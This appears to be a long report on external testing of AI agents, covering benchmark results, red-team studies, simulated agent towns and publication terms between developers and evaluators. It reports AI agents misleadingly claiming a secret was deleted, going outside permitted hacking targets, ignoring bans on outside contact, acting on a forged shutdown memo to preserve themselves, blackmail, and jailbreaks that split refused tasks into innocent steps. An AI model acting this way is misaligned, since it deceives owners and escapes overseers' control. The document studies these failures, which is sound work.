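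Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on a long list. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but their own figures show that GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in the contractor market, a ratio of 4.5.

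The harm to customers is also less certain than the preference itself. In a related test of whether agents favour businesses at the top of a list, the researchers used three identical businesses. If they also used identical businesses to test the order of offers, an agent lost nothing by accepting the first one. Accepting the first offer would leave customers worse off only if a better one was still to come.

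The models differed more clearly in how they responded to manipulation. Dishonest descriptions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while planted instructions often diverted all payments from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to the dishonest business. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, so the comparison is better evidence of how much models vary than of how agents on sale today behave.

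SafeArena's best-known result is the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o completes, but Tur and colleagues give two figures for it. Their abstract gives 34.7%, while their conclusion gives 22.8%, compared with 34.4% of safe requests. The lower figure corresponds to 57 of the 250 harmful tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 250 gives 34.7%, but 52 out of 150 does, and people wrote 150 of the harmful tasks by hand. The higher figure therefore probably comes from the language model judge's scores on those 150 tasks alone.

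The two scoring methods also give different results for Qwen2-VL 72B, an open-weight model. The judge recorded completed harm in 27.3% of the model's runs, compared with 26.0% for the programs and 22.2% for human annotators. These gaps are small compared with the differences between models, but it is worth checking which figure is being used when comparing SafeArena with another benchmark.

Tur and colleagues use the paired tasks to separate safety from incompetence, by calculating a normalised safety score:

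score = 1 − (pairs where the agent completed both tasks ÷ pairs where it completed the safe task)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55%, meaning it also carried out the harmful twin of 45% of the safe tasks it completed. GPT-4o scored 31.7% and Qwen 21.5%. The score only partly corrects for agents that fail at harmful tasks instead of refusing them. An agent that never refused but completed a random half of all its tasks would score about 50%, close to Claude. In practice, Llama 3.2 90B refused only 11.4% of harmful requests, against 31.4% for GPT-4o, and still scored slightly higher. The safety score and the refusal rate are therefore most useful together.

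One of the SafeArena researchers took 49 harmful tasks that Claude had refused and broke each one into a series of innocent-looking steps. Claude then completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts. All of SafeArena's requests are openly harmful, so the test can't measure how an agent handles a request that might be legitimate, such as deleting every post by one user.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, as Shapira and colleagues summarise it, models with access to sensitive information sometimes acted like malicious insiders when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced replacement. The researchers designed the scenarios so that harm would be an obvious way out. The study is good evidence that a model can choose blackmail without being asked to, but it doesn't estimate how often an office assistant would face such a situation or how often it would then cause harm.

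### A university study without a developer

*Agents of Chaos* has 38 authors, none of whom lists a developer as an affiliation. Northeastern University led the work, with coauthors from institutions including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and the Hebrew University. The funding note lists a gift from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative that established an AI institute at Harvard. The paper acknowledges OpenClaw's contributors for the software but mentions no money, credits or special access from a model provider.

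Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Because they could try anything they thought of, they found failures that a benchmark's designers might not have anticipated.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. She then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it and twice approved a more drastic step, Ash reset its email program and lost access to its mail. It reported that the secret was gone, although the data was still recoverable. In another case, an agent refused to give a stranger a Social Security number but then forwarded him the whole email thread, which contained the number.

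The agents resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher explained that it was only an exercise. Two others rejected a message from a researcher who posed as their owner and claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim poorly, by asking for confirmation through the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly stolen.

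Shapira and colleagues list 16 numbered cases, including several of these successes. Their abstract counts eleven representative cases, and elsewhere they count ten serious vulnerabilities. These totals are not failure rates, which they say they didn't set out to estimate. Calculating a rate requires a count of comparable attempts, but people invented their own attacks and changed them as they went, so a conversation of fifty messages could be counted as one attempt or fifty. An upgrade on 10 February also changed the software, repairing scheduled tasks that had often failed to run.

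The eleven cases prove that such failures happen, but not how often. The cases also can't be used to rank the models. Ash ran on Kimi, and the two agents that rejected the impostor ran on Claude, but they had different owners and faced different attacks. Another Kimi agent kept refusing when a researcher pressed it to alter stored emails.

The set-up went against OpenClaw's security warnings that its agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to channels such as Discord. The researchers also removed default limits on what the agents could do. Some of the failures therefore reflect bad configuration, and an owner who followed these warnings would probably have been safer from them. Others depend less on configuration. For example, an agent that wrongly reports deleting something could mislead its owner as easily as a stranger.

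Shapira and colleagues state these choices openly and call the result a "homebrewed" system. The choices would have mattered more if they had published a percentage, because readers might have applied it to every OpenClaw user. To find out how much the security advice helps, another group could run the same attacks on two sets of agents, one with the recommended settings and one without. A university could do this without a developer's help, though it would need to choose the attacks in advance and repeat each one many times.

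### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Emergence AI, which builds agent systems for businesses, runs simulations that last for weeks. Its environment, Emergence World, is a simulated town where agents live together under shared rules. Six employees wrote the company's first paper (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). They argue that most tests give an agent one task and score it within hours, while a deployed agent may work for months and change its behaviour during that time.

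The first run, in May, had five worlds of ten agents each. According to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, the rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no recorded violence, while those on Gemini 3 Flash committed 111 arsons. The agents on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes, and all ten were dead within four days. In a world with several models, Claude agents also took part in theft and intimidation.

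The second run, published in September 2026, added staged emergencies. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports seven worlds, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight. Inc. Russia describes seven worlds with one model each and an eighth that mixed models, which probably explains the difference. Most worlds ran for 16 days, and the mixed one ran for 21. None of this coverage mentions an academic partner, so the September run also looks like the company's own work.

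Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents malicious links and instructions. Agents in all seven surviving worlds recognised the attack and warned the others, so they would have passed a test that scored only threat recognition. However, some still interacted with the harmful material or saved it to memory as useful technical information, and one tried to open a malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended.

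On the tenth day, every agent received a forged memo about a planned law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. No town's agents checked the claim before acting on it. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini agents passed a law to preserve their legacy. Several DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating.

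The main strength of the runs is their length, because a short test could not have caught an agent returning to a malicious link two days later. But each model had only one world of its own per run. Ten agents that talk to each other all day don't provide ten independent results, since one early quarrel can affect everything that follows. Grok's world ended on about the fourth day in both runs, which is some evidence of a lasting pattern, although the company used different versions of the model. Repeating each world ten times would help much more than adding more models.

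Emergence also has a commercial interest in how it presents the results, because it sells systems for managing agents. After the first run, its chief executive, Satya Nitta, said publicly that no amount of safeguards inside a model could make such agents predictable, and that they needed an outer layer of mathematically verified controls. The simulations didn't compare such a layer with the alternatives, though the agents' behaviour may well support his view. Akkil and colleagues link to a public code repository, so outside researchers can at least examine the environment.

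### When isolation fails

According to Inc. Russia, the agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in one of Emergence's simulated towns concluded that their economy needed contact with people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. They continued despite four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions, and stopped only when the researchers closed off the means of contact. The agents then adopted a "vow of silence", and their messages to one another fell by about 81%.

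An instruction banning contact tests whether an agent obeys, but it doesn't block contact if the agent disobeys. UK AISI had the same problem in a fictional cybersecurity exercise. According to Scientific American, it reported in August 2026 that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 19 such actions in 122 runs, 17 by an agent on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

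In the worst case, an agent tried to manipulate a real person, though Stanciuc reports that no real harm resulted. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of containment. At most 19 of the 122 runs (about 16%) involved unwanted actions, and fewer did if any run involved more than one. These figures come from one scenario, so they don't give a general rate for either model.

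Also in 2026, developers' agents reached real companies during tests that involved Irregular, a contractor that carries out security evaluations. Using a contractor makes it harder to assign responsibility, because the developer supplies the model and knows how it tends to behave, while whoever builds the environment controls the network. The network's connections will go unchecked if each assumes that the other has checked them.

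After the UK tests, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly blamed UK AISI. Anthropic said it would investigate with the institute. OpenAI acknowledged that both of its agents had violated the rules on internet access and promised to help strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests. It remains unclear from these replies who would have had to compensate a victim.

Shapira and colleagues also ask who was to blame when Ash reset its email. The possible culprits include the researcher who asked for the reset, the owner who set no access controls, OpenClaw's developers and the model's provider. The case against OpenClaw's developers is weaker than they suggest, because the research team had overridden the software's default settings to give the agents unrestricted access. In a joint test, too, the party that loosened a restriction is an obvious place to start when assigning responsibility.

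A company might have to pay for harm its agents cause, either because it is liable for a defective product or because it must return profits it made unjustly at others' expense. But courts have no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents, so partners can't count on the law to divide responsibility and need to do so in their agreement.

The failures of 2026 suggest that this agreement should name one party to control the network and test its limits before the first run, and should list the real services that an agent may reach. The developer must tell the builder before switching off safeguards. Someone must also watch the runs as they happen and be able to cut the connection, since Emergence's agents carried on through four rounds of restrictions.

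The partners also need to decide who keeps the full record of each run and who warns the people an agent has contacted. The builder of the environment will usually see a problem first, but the developer may have to find out whether the same model has done the same thing elsewhere. A university should take particular care to settle who pays for damage to real systems. It may be able to build a convincing simulated bank with a few students, but it is much less able than a developer to pay if an agent harms a real bank.

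## What partners may publish: confidentiality, disclosure and redaction

The agreement that divides responsibility for a joint test usually also controls what the testers may publish. Suppose a university group tests the email assistant and writes that it hid a wrong payment in 12 of 100 runs. The developer reads the draft and objects that it names the wrong version of the model, that an appendix prints confidential monitoring rules, and that the sentence about hidden payments is unfair. Correcting the version makes the paper more accurate, and removing the rules takes out some detail without changing the finding. But if the developer can also delete the sentence about hidden payments, or delay the paper until the group softens that sentence, it has a veto over findings. A contract can cover all these changes with the phrase "review and approval", so researchers need to know on what grounds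 the company may object and who settles disputes.

### Testing without an agreement

Many academics have no contract with a developer beyond the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account. OpenAI's 2025 terms of use forbade customers to bypass its safety measures. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned jailbreaks and prompt injection aimed at harmful output unless the company had authorised them. Much research on agents consists of such attacks. A group that plants a hidden instruction in its own test mailbox may break the terms even though it harms nobody. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can end a study halfway through. A lawsuit is much less likely, but the possibility may deter a doctoral student who has no lawyer.

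Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked developers to make two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research if the researchers followed its rules for reporting findings. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for that research. A company can't easily tell a researcher's prompts from a criminal's, so Longpre and colleagues suggested having independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

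The legal promise would give little protection to criminals who call themselves researchers, because a company can judge afterwards whether somebody reported a flaw or exploited it. The technical promise is harder to keep, because the company has to decide whom to trust while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. Neither promise would cover everything that can go wrong with an agent. For example, a developer can give up its own right to sue, but not that of someone whose website the agent attacks during a test.

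OpenAI and Anthropic both invite reports of ordinary security holes and promise not to sue people who follow their rules. They have treated misbehaviour by the model itself more cautiously. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers unless they also had a verifiable effect on security. Anthropic has paid invited testers to find jailbreaks.

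Flaws in agents can fall on both sides of this division. An email that makes an assistant forward a bank statement exposes private data, as a security hole does, but it works through instructions that the model follows. Because a researcher's protection may depend on how the company classifies the flaw, getting written permission before starting is safest. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem because it has no account that the company could suspend.

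### Notice and time to fix

Researchers who find a serious flaw usually tell the developer before they tell the public. In software security, they often set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. The delay protects users for a while, and the deadline stops the maker from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

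Weaknesses in a language model can be hard to repair. Before Zou and his colleagues published their method for automatically generating attack strings in 2023, they notified the companies whose models they had attacked. They expected some of the strings in their paper to stop working soon, but doubted that anyone knew how to fix the underlying weakness. A company can quickly block a particular string, but the method can still generate new ones. If the researchers had agreed to wait for a complete repair, they might still not have published. Researchers who agree to a delay should therefore ask for an end date, because an open-ended delay in effect lets the company block publication.

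Notifying developers is also slow when a flaw affects several companies. An independent researcher who found the attack template that beat nine models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena would have had to contact every developer and work out each one's reporting rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed three changes to deal with this. Researchers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the system and explains how to reproduce the problem. Developers would run reporting programmes that cover much more than security holes, with legal protection for people who report in good faith. A central body would then pass each report to all the companies affected.

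The central body is the most useful part of the scheme for academics, who would have to write only one report. It would also attract attackers, since it would hold working attacks on many products. Somebody would have to pay for it and decide which companies could see an attack before the public did. A smaller developer left off that list and its customers would be at a disadvantage.

### What a confidentiality agreement covers

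Researchers who want access to an unreleased model, or one with weaker safeguards, generally have to sign a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, testers may use their results in non-commercial research and academic publications, but they must first get OpenAI's written approval of the text. They also may not disclose confidential information without permission.

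OpenAI's broad definition of confidential information includes the testers' own work, the terms of the contract, and everything an unreleased model produces. A model's status is judged on the day the testers want to publish, so some results may stop being confidential once the model launches. However, the definition also applies to individual versions and snapshots. If a tester found in March that a checkpoint hides wrong payments, and OpenAI trained this out before releasing a different version in May, the March results would still be confidential because the public never got that checkpoint. The rule therefore withholds the most information about problems that a company has fixed, or that arose in models it decided not to sell.

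In one excerpt, the secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets. This is better than permanent secrecy, but developers replace their models every few months, so by then the finding may be useful only to historians and to people studying how training changes behaviour.

The excerpts seem to come from more than one contract, since they call the tester a "supplier" in one place and a "researcher" in another. In the passage about researchers, the confidentiality rule does not cover publications based on the model's public version, while the passage about suppliers requires written approval before any publication. An academic shown only a summary of "OpenAI's terms" would need to ask which passage applies.

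### Review before publication

Companies differ in how much control they have over the final text. The Future of Life Institute listed several arrangements in its 2025 survey of developers. Evaluators have the most freedom when they can publish without the company's approval once the model is released. In another arrangement, they publish independently after the company has reviewed and perhaps redacted the report. A company can also promise in advance to print an independent report unredacted in its own model card. Evaluators have the least control when the company reviews the report and publishes it itself.

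OpenAI states that it reviews and approves outside testers' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. Those aims are reasonable, and a developer may well know that a tester has misread a log. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those aims, set a deadline for its answer, or specify what happens if it refuses. Unless another part of the contract covers these points, OpenAI could block a paper because it disliked the conclusion.

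There is no public evidence here that OpenAI has used its review to block publication. OpenAI points to reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1, all published after review. These reports show that OpenAI does approve publication, but they don't show how often it asked for changes. They also don't show whether it rejected any reports, because a rejected report would not be on the list.

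### Apollo's terms with OpenAI

The agreement that Apollo Research announced in November 2026 puts clearer limits on OpenAI. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and describes as essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The contract excerpts from 2025, by contrast, made the terms themselves confidential.

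Apollo will publish two reports on its four questions, one about training and the other about tests, internal use and detecting a model's reasoning. According to Apollo's summary of the terms, quoted by thezvi, each report will describe the methods, the conclusions and the questions Apollo could not assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion. It may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them.

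If Apollo found records of an internal agent deliberately hiding a wrong payment, and those records also revealed how OpenAI's monitoring works, OpenAI could ask Apollo to take them out of the report. Apollo could still write that it had found an attempt at concealment and explain that readers can't see the best evidence for it, but readers would have to take the finding on trust. If OpenAI then disputed the finding in public, outsiders would have no way to tell who was right.

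The ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable is also hard to enforce. Almost any detailed account of misbehaviour inside a company contains something confidential, so a company that wants to hide an embarrassing record can usually cite a legitimate reason for redacting it. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions helps more than the ban, because it doesn't depend on proving OpenAI's motive.

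Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what it learns in discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system missed a week of agents' work. Apollo could check the monitoring records and, if it found the gap, report it subject to the usual redactions. If the records were unclear, Apollo would need OpenAI to formally attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

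The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and may know only part of the story. It also gives OpenAI the final say over anything that exists only in its employees' memories. Readers could take a refusal as a sign that something was missing, but it would be a weak sign if OpenAI's lawyers declined many requests out of routine caution. It would help if Apollo published how many attestations it had requested and how many it had received.

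Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. Unlike the redaction rules, this design makes omissions from a published report easier to detect. Apollo and OpenAI have already named the four claims under examination, so readers will notice if a report has no verdict on one of them. If Apollo had started with only a general brief, outsiders would not know which findings had been left out.

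### Transluce's terms, and who settles a dispute

The non-profit research lab Transluce accepted a tighter restriction in its pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. If the internal model proved deceptive and the released ones did not, the public report could include only the favorable results. OpenAI may also request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover most of what an outsider sees inside a company.

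Transluce has two safeguards against this. It will report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which Zico Kolter was appointed to chair in 2024, has power over releases and will see what is withheld from the public. Disagreements about redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, so every stage stays within OpenAI's own structure.

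It is less clear whether Apollo or OpenAI would have the final say over redactions. Apollo writes that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which suggests that Apollo could refuse. In OpenAI's account, relayed by Boise State Public Radio, assessors publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. The difference may matter only when the two disagree about whether something is confidential, but a published rule would be useful in those cases.

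In early December, before Apollo had issued its first report, its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the audit. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

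Without that detail, outsiders can't judge who is right about the access. The exchange shows that Apollo could object in public during the pilot, which a tester bound to keep its contract secret could hardly have done. Speaking up may still be risky, since Apollo depends on Chen's company for further access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If that happens, Apollo's right to explain why may be the most important part of its agreement.

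### Releasing the data

A company that lets its partners publish a paper may still withhold the data. Amazon owns the attack records from its university contest, and Gray Swan divided its records between governments, developers and the public. OpenAI treats the output of unreleased models as confidential, including transcripts as well as conclusions.

Partners have good reasons to withhold working attacks, but fewer to withhold everything. They can often publish the scoring rules, the number of runs, the number of failures in each category and a few transcripts with the dangerous parts removed. Another group could then at least check the arithmetic and repeat the test on a different model. A company will agree to such a list more readily before the test than after it has seen the results.

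### What universities insist on

Many universities refuse sponsored research if the sponsor can suppress the results. Stanford's policy on openness in research, for example, bars research programmes that require secrecy. It allows a sponsor to delay publication for up to 90 days to apply for a patent or comment on the manuscript, provided there is no reason at the start to expect that the sponsor would try to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes.

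The contract clause that OpenAI published in 2025 would be hard to reconcile with this policy, since it requires written approval and sets no time limit. A Stanford researcher would probably need the university to negotiate different terms. American export rules give universities another reason to resist a veto. The rules exempt fundamental research from many restrictions on sharing technology with foreign nationals, but only if the researchers are free to publish. A short review to protect patents or the sponsor's own secrets doesn't endanger the exemption, but a general right of approval can, which is a serious concern for a laboratory with students from several countries.

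Apollo's terms fall between the two. Like Stanford's policy, they bar the company from suppressing a finding because it is unwelcome. But Apollo's summary gives no deadline for OpenAI's review, and OpenAI may remove evidence as well as comment on it. A university could reasonably consider losing its main evidence a substantive change. Apollo's terms also expressly let it tell readers what OpenAI removed and why it matters, a right Stanford's policy doesn't spell out.

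The difference is partly due to where the evidence comes from. A university group that builds its own test and runs it on a public model produces its own data, so a sponsor can claim little in the paper as secret. Apollo's evidence will come largely from OpenAI's training records and internal logs. A university that worked with the same material would face the same demands, and a policy designed to stop sponsors from suppressing results wouldn't settle how much of a company's own records the university may publish. For academics who want to work inside a developer, the best arrangement might combine Stanford's deadline with Apollo's right to explain redactions, neither of which would require the company to reveal a real secret.

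### The dismissals of October 2026

Publication rules depend on employees knowing what they may tell outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who later criticised its terms for embedded assessors. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and both linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

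Korbak, who had been the technical contact at OpenAI for the evaluator METR, wrote that the company told him orally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had said or done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

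Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

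OpenAI said it fired all three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests work with an outside group was at least part of the complaint. METR declined to comment.

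OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the policies it says the researchers broke. It is therefore unclear whether anything confidential reached METR, or whether anyone shared it without permission. It is also unclear whether the official reason was a pretext, as the three allege. Both accounts could be partly true. Employees whose job is to brief outside investigators must make many small decisions about what to share, and a company could honestly object to some of those decisions while also being glad to lose a critic.

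Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that prediction, although the agreement covered narrower work than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees is harder to observe. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. Apollo's list of authorised employees could help, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. Apollo's team must still involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on the list, and the events of October give those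 employees a reason to keep quiet.

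## Why companies and academics write joint preprints

Outside testers take up a developer's staff time and may embarrass it in public, yet developers keep inviting them and often add their own employees as coauthors. The testers accept limits on what they may publish. Each side must expect to gain something. The partners have stated some of their reasons, and their conduct reveals others, for example in who receives the attack data. Outsiders can only infer the rest. A stated reason may not be the main one, because a company gains little by announcing that a safety study will help it win customers.

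### What developers gain

Developers' most tangible gain is a supply of working attacks on their own models. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, for example, gave each participating developer the attacks on its models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) state that they share this data to support research on robustness. They also sorted the attacks into 27 strategies. The most successful imitated the agent's own reasoning and worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Against GPT and Claude models, text that copied the markers between messages was also among the most effective. A developer can train its model against a specific weakness like this, which it couldn't do with an overall success rate alone.

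Some developers say they need outside expertise. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces agreements to test its models with the American and British government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI. Microsoft writes that tests for national security risks depend on knowledge "uniquely held" by such institutions. It also says it wants to build public trust in AI and to use what it learns in its own products. Public trust is also a commercial interest for Microsoft, since it sells AI systems.

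Recruitment is visible in the results of fellowships. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows went on to join the company.

Joint work also gives developers a say in how agents are measured. Anthropic proposed the Arena and Meta helped build its scenarios, but it is only an inference that either company took part to gain this influence. Anthropic may simply have considered hidden attacks dangerous. Microsoft is more open about this aim, stating that it will develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for evaluation with NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI.

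NIST also runs a consortium where companies and universities can contribute to standards for measuring AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had grown to about 280 members and that one of its six groups would work on testing and evaluation. NIST accepts qualified members on a first-come, first-served basis. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has influenced a standard through it.

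### How Reflection used outside tests

A developer can also benefit from a joint study it did not help write. Reflection's report on Beam, its first open-weight model, draws on Gray Swan's competition and on several private tests.

Reflection first ran its own test of indirect prompt injection, using one fixed message that posed as the user. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives attack success rates of 3.1% and 3.6% on two sets of tasks. These fell to 0.3% and 0% when the company added a short instruction telling the agent to treat the contents of emails and web pages as data, never as orders. Reflection warns that the figures don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

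Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, the firm's automated attacker, which made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but in prompt injection and three other areas, Shade found at least one working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan used different agent software, without Reflection's added instruction, so the results aren't directly comparable with the company's own. Still, a customer who saw only the company's figures might have thought Beam almost immune. That risk is the best technical reason for a developer to bring in outsiders. Even Shade may have understated the problem, because Gray Swan had trained its injection attacker against Claude models, and one trained against Beam might have done better.

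The way Reflection presents these tests suggests that reputation matters too. It lists seven entries as third-party assurance before release. Four involve Gray Swan, and one is Reflection's internal red teaming, which is not third-party. Another, IPI Black, is a public contest that was still running when the report came out, so it could not yet provide any assurance. For the Arena, Reflection names the British and American institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as Gray Swan's partners. In the accompanying text, it describes the competition but doesn't interpret Beam's result.

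Reflection is co-sponsoring the IPI Black contest with other developers and says it wants to support the field and promote better models and safeguards. It also calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind, though as a sponsor it has an interest in saying so.

However, Reflection published some unflattering results that a company interested only in advertising would have left out. In one of Gray Swan's tests, Beam could finish a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted targets, and it did so in four of five runs.

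Outside results can also support a developer's own judgement of risk. Irregular, the security contractor, found that Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the type, but completed none of the longer operations. Reflection says this is consistent with its "Limited" rating for Beam's cyber risk. An outside test would probably make such a rating more convincing to regulators, but Reflection doesn't give this as its purpose, so the motive is an inference.

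### What academics gain

Academics have said publicly that they want access to strong models. The adviser to the Illinois team in the Amazon contest, for example, welcomed the contest as the team's first chance to apply its ideas to a strong model. Academics also receive computing through grants and fellowships.

Academics also say that company money helps their students. Mace AI, a company that tests agents, is funding a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's laboratory at the University of Virginia. Agarwal said the support would expand the lab's work and create opportunities for students and researchers. He didn't mention jobs, but testing agents with a company may also help students find work later, since it gives them relevant experience and a contact there.

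Academics also gain publications. The 2025 attack competition collected 1.8 million attempts, far more than a university laboratory could easily pay for, and the resulting paper appeared at a leading conference. *AgentHarm*, the benchmark of harmful requests, came out in 2024 and appeared at another leading conference the following year. However, a paper with dozens of authors helps a doctoral student's career less than one the student leads, so students may prefer a small project with a company to a place on a large one.

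Academics may also hope their work has a practical effect. Stephen Turner, an assistant dean at Virginia, warned that companies and universities were giving agents sensitive permissions faster than anyone could explain the agents' decisions. A group that finds a flaw in an agent can publish it and hope the developer notices. If the developer is a partner, somebody at the company already has a reason to read the result. This advantage is an inference, and the partner can still decide not to act.

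### What evaluation companies and government institutes gain

Evaluation companies gain customers and a test that people recognise. Four entries in a developer's launch report are valuable publicity for Gray Swan, whether or not it planned them. The private attack set also attracts developers, because they can't easily get a comparable score without Gray Swan. Dziemian and colleagues offer to evaluate models on the full benchmark on request. Developers receive only part of the attack set, so they can't train on all of it. Withholding the rest also helps Gray Swan commercially, though the company states only the scientific reason.

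Mace AI also has mixed reasons. Greg Frank, its chief scientist, said that university research gives people a place to develop methods that others can inspect and verify. He asked how to measure harm spread across several agents, which examining each one separately might miss. A company could reasonably want a university to work on such a question before anyone knows whether the answer has commercial value. But the partnership also serves as marketing, since Mace ends its announcement of the fellowship by inviting readers to get in touch about "independent testing".

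Government institutes have stated their reasons most clearly. CAISI plans to use the Arena's data to improve its own tests and to suggest better designs for future competitions. It also thinks such comparisons can help people judge the risks of models they might adopt. UK AISI, which helped sponsor the competition and received the same data, presumably has similar reasons.

The American institute may also need to show that it is useful. Its name has changed twice since the start of 2025, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is why Reflection uses that name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials in October 2026. This much reorganisation would give the institute good reason to publish work with well-known companies,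 though that is an inference.

### Why the result is so often a preprint

A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review, the process in which independent specialists criticise a paper and advise on whether to publish it. Review can take months, and by the time it ends, developers may have replaced the models that the paper tested. The 2025 attack competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* illustrates this timing.

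| Date | Event | Time since the test ended |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Participants attack agents built with 22 models | – |
| July 2025 | The preprint appears | Three to four months |
| Last quarter of 2025 | Gray Swan holds the first round of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Six to nine months |
| December 2025 | The peer-reviewed paper appears at the NeurIPS conference | Eight months |

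Readers who waited for the reviewed paper would have seen the results about five months after the preprint made them public, around the time Gray Swan was testing newer models with new scenarios.

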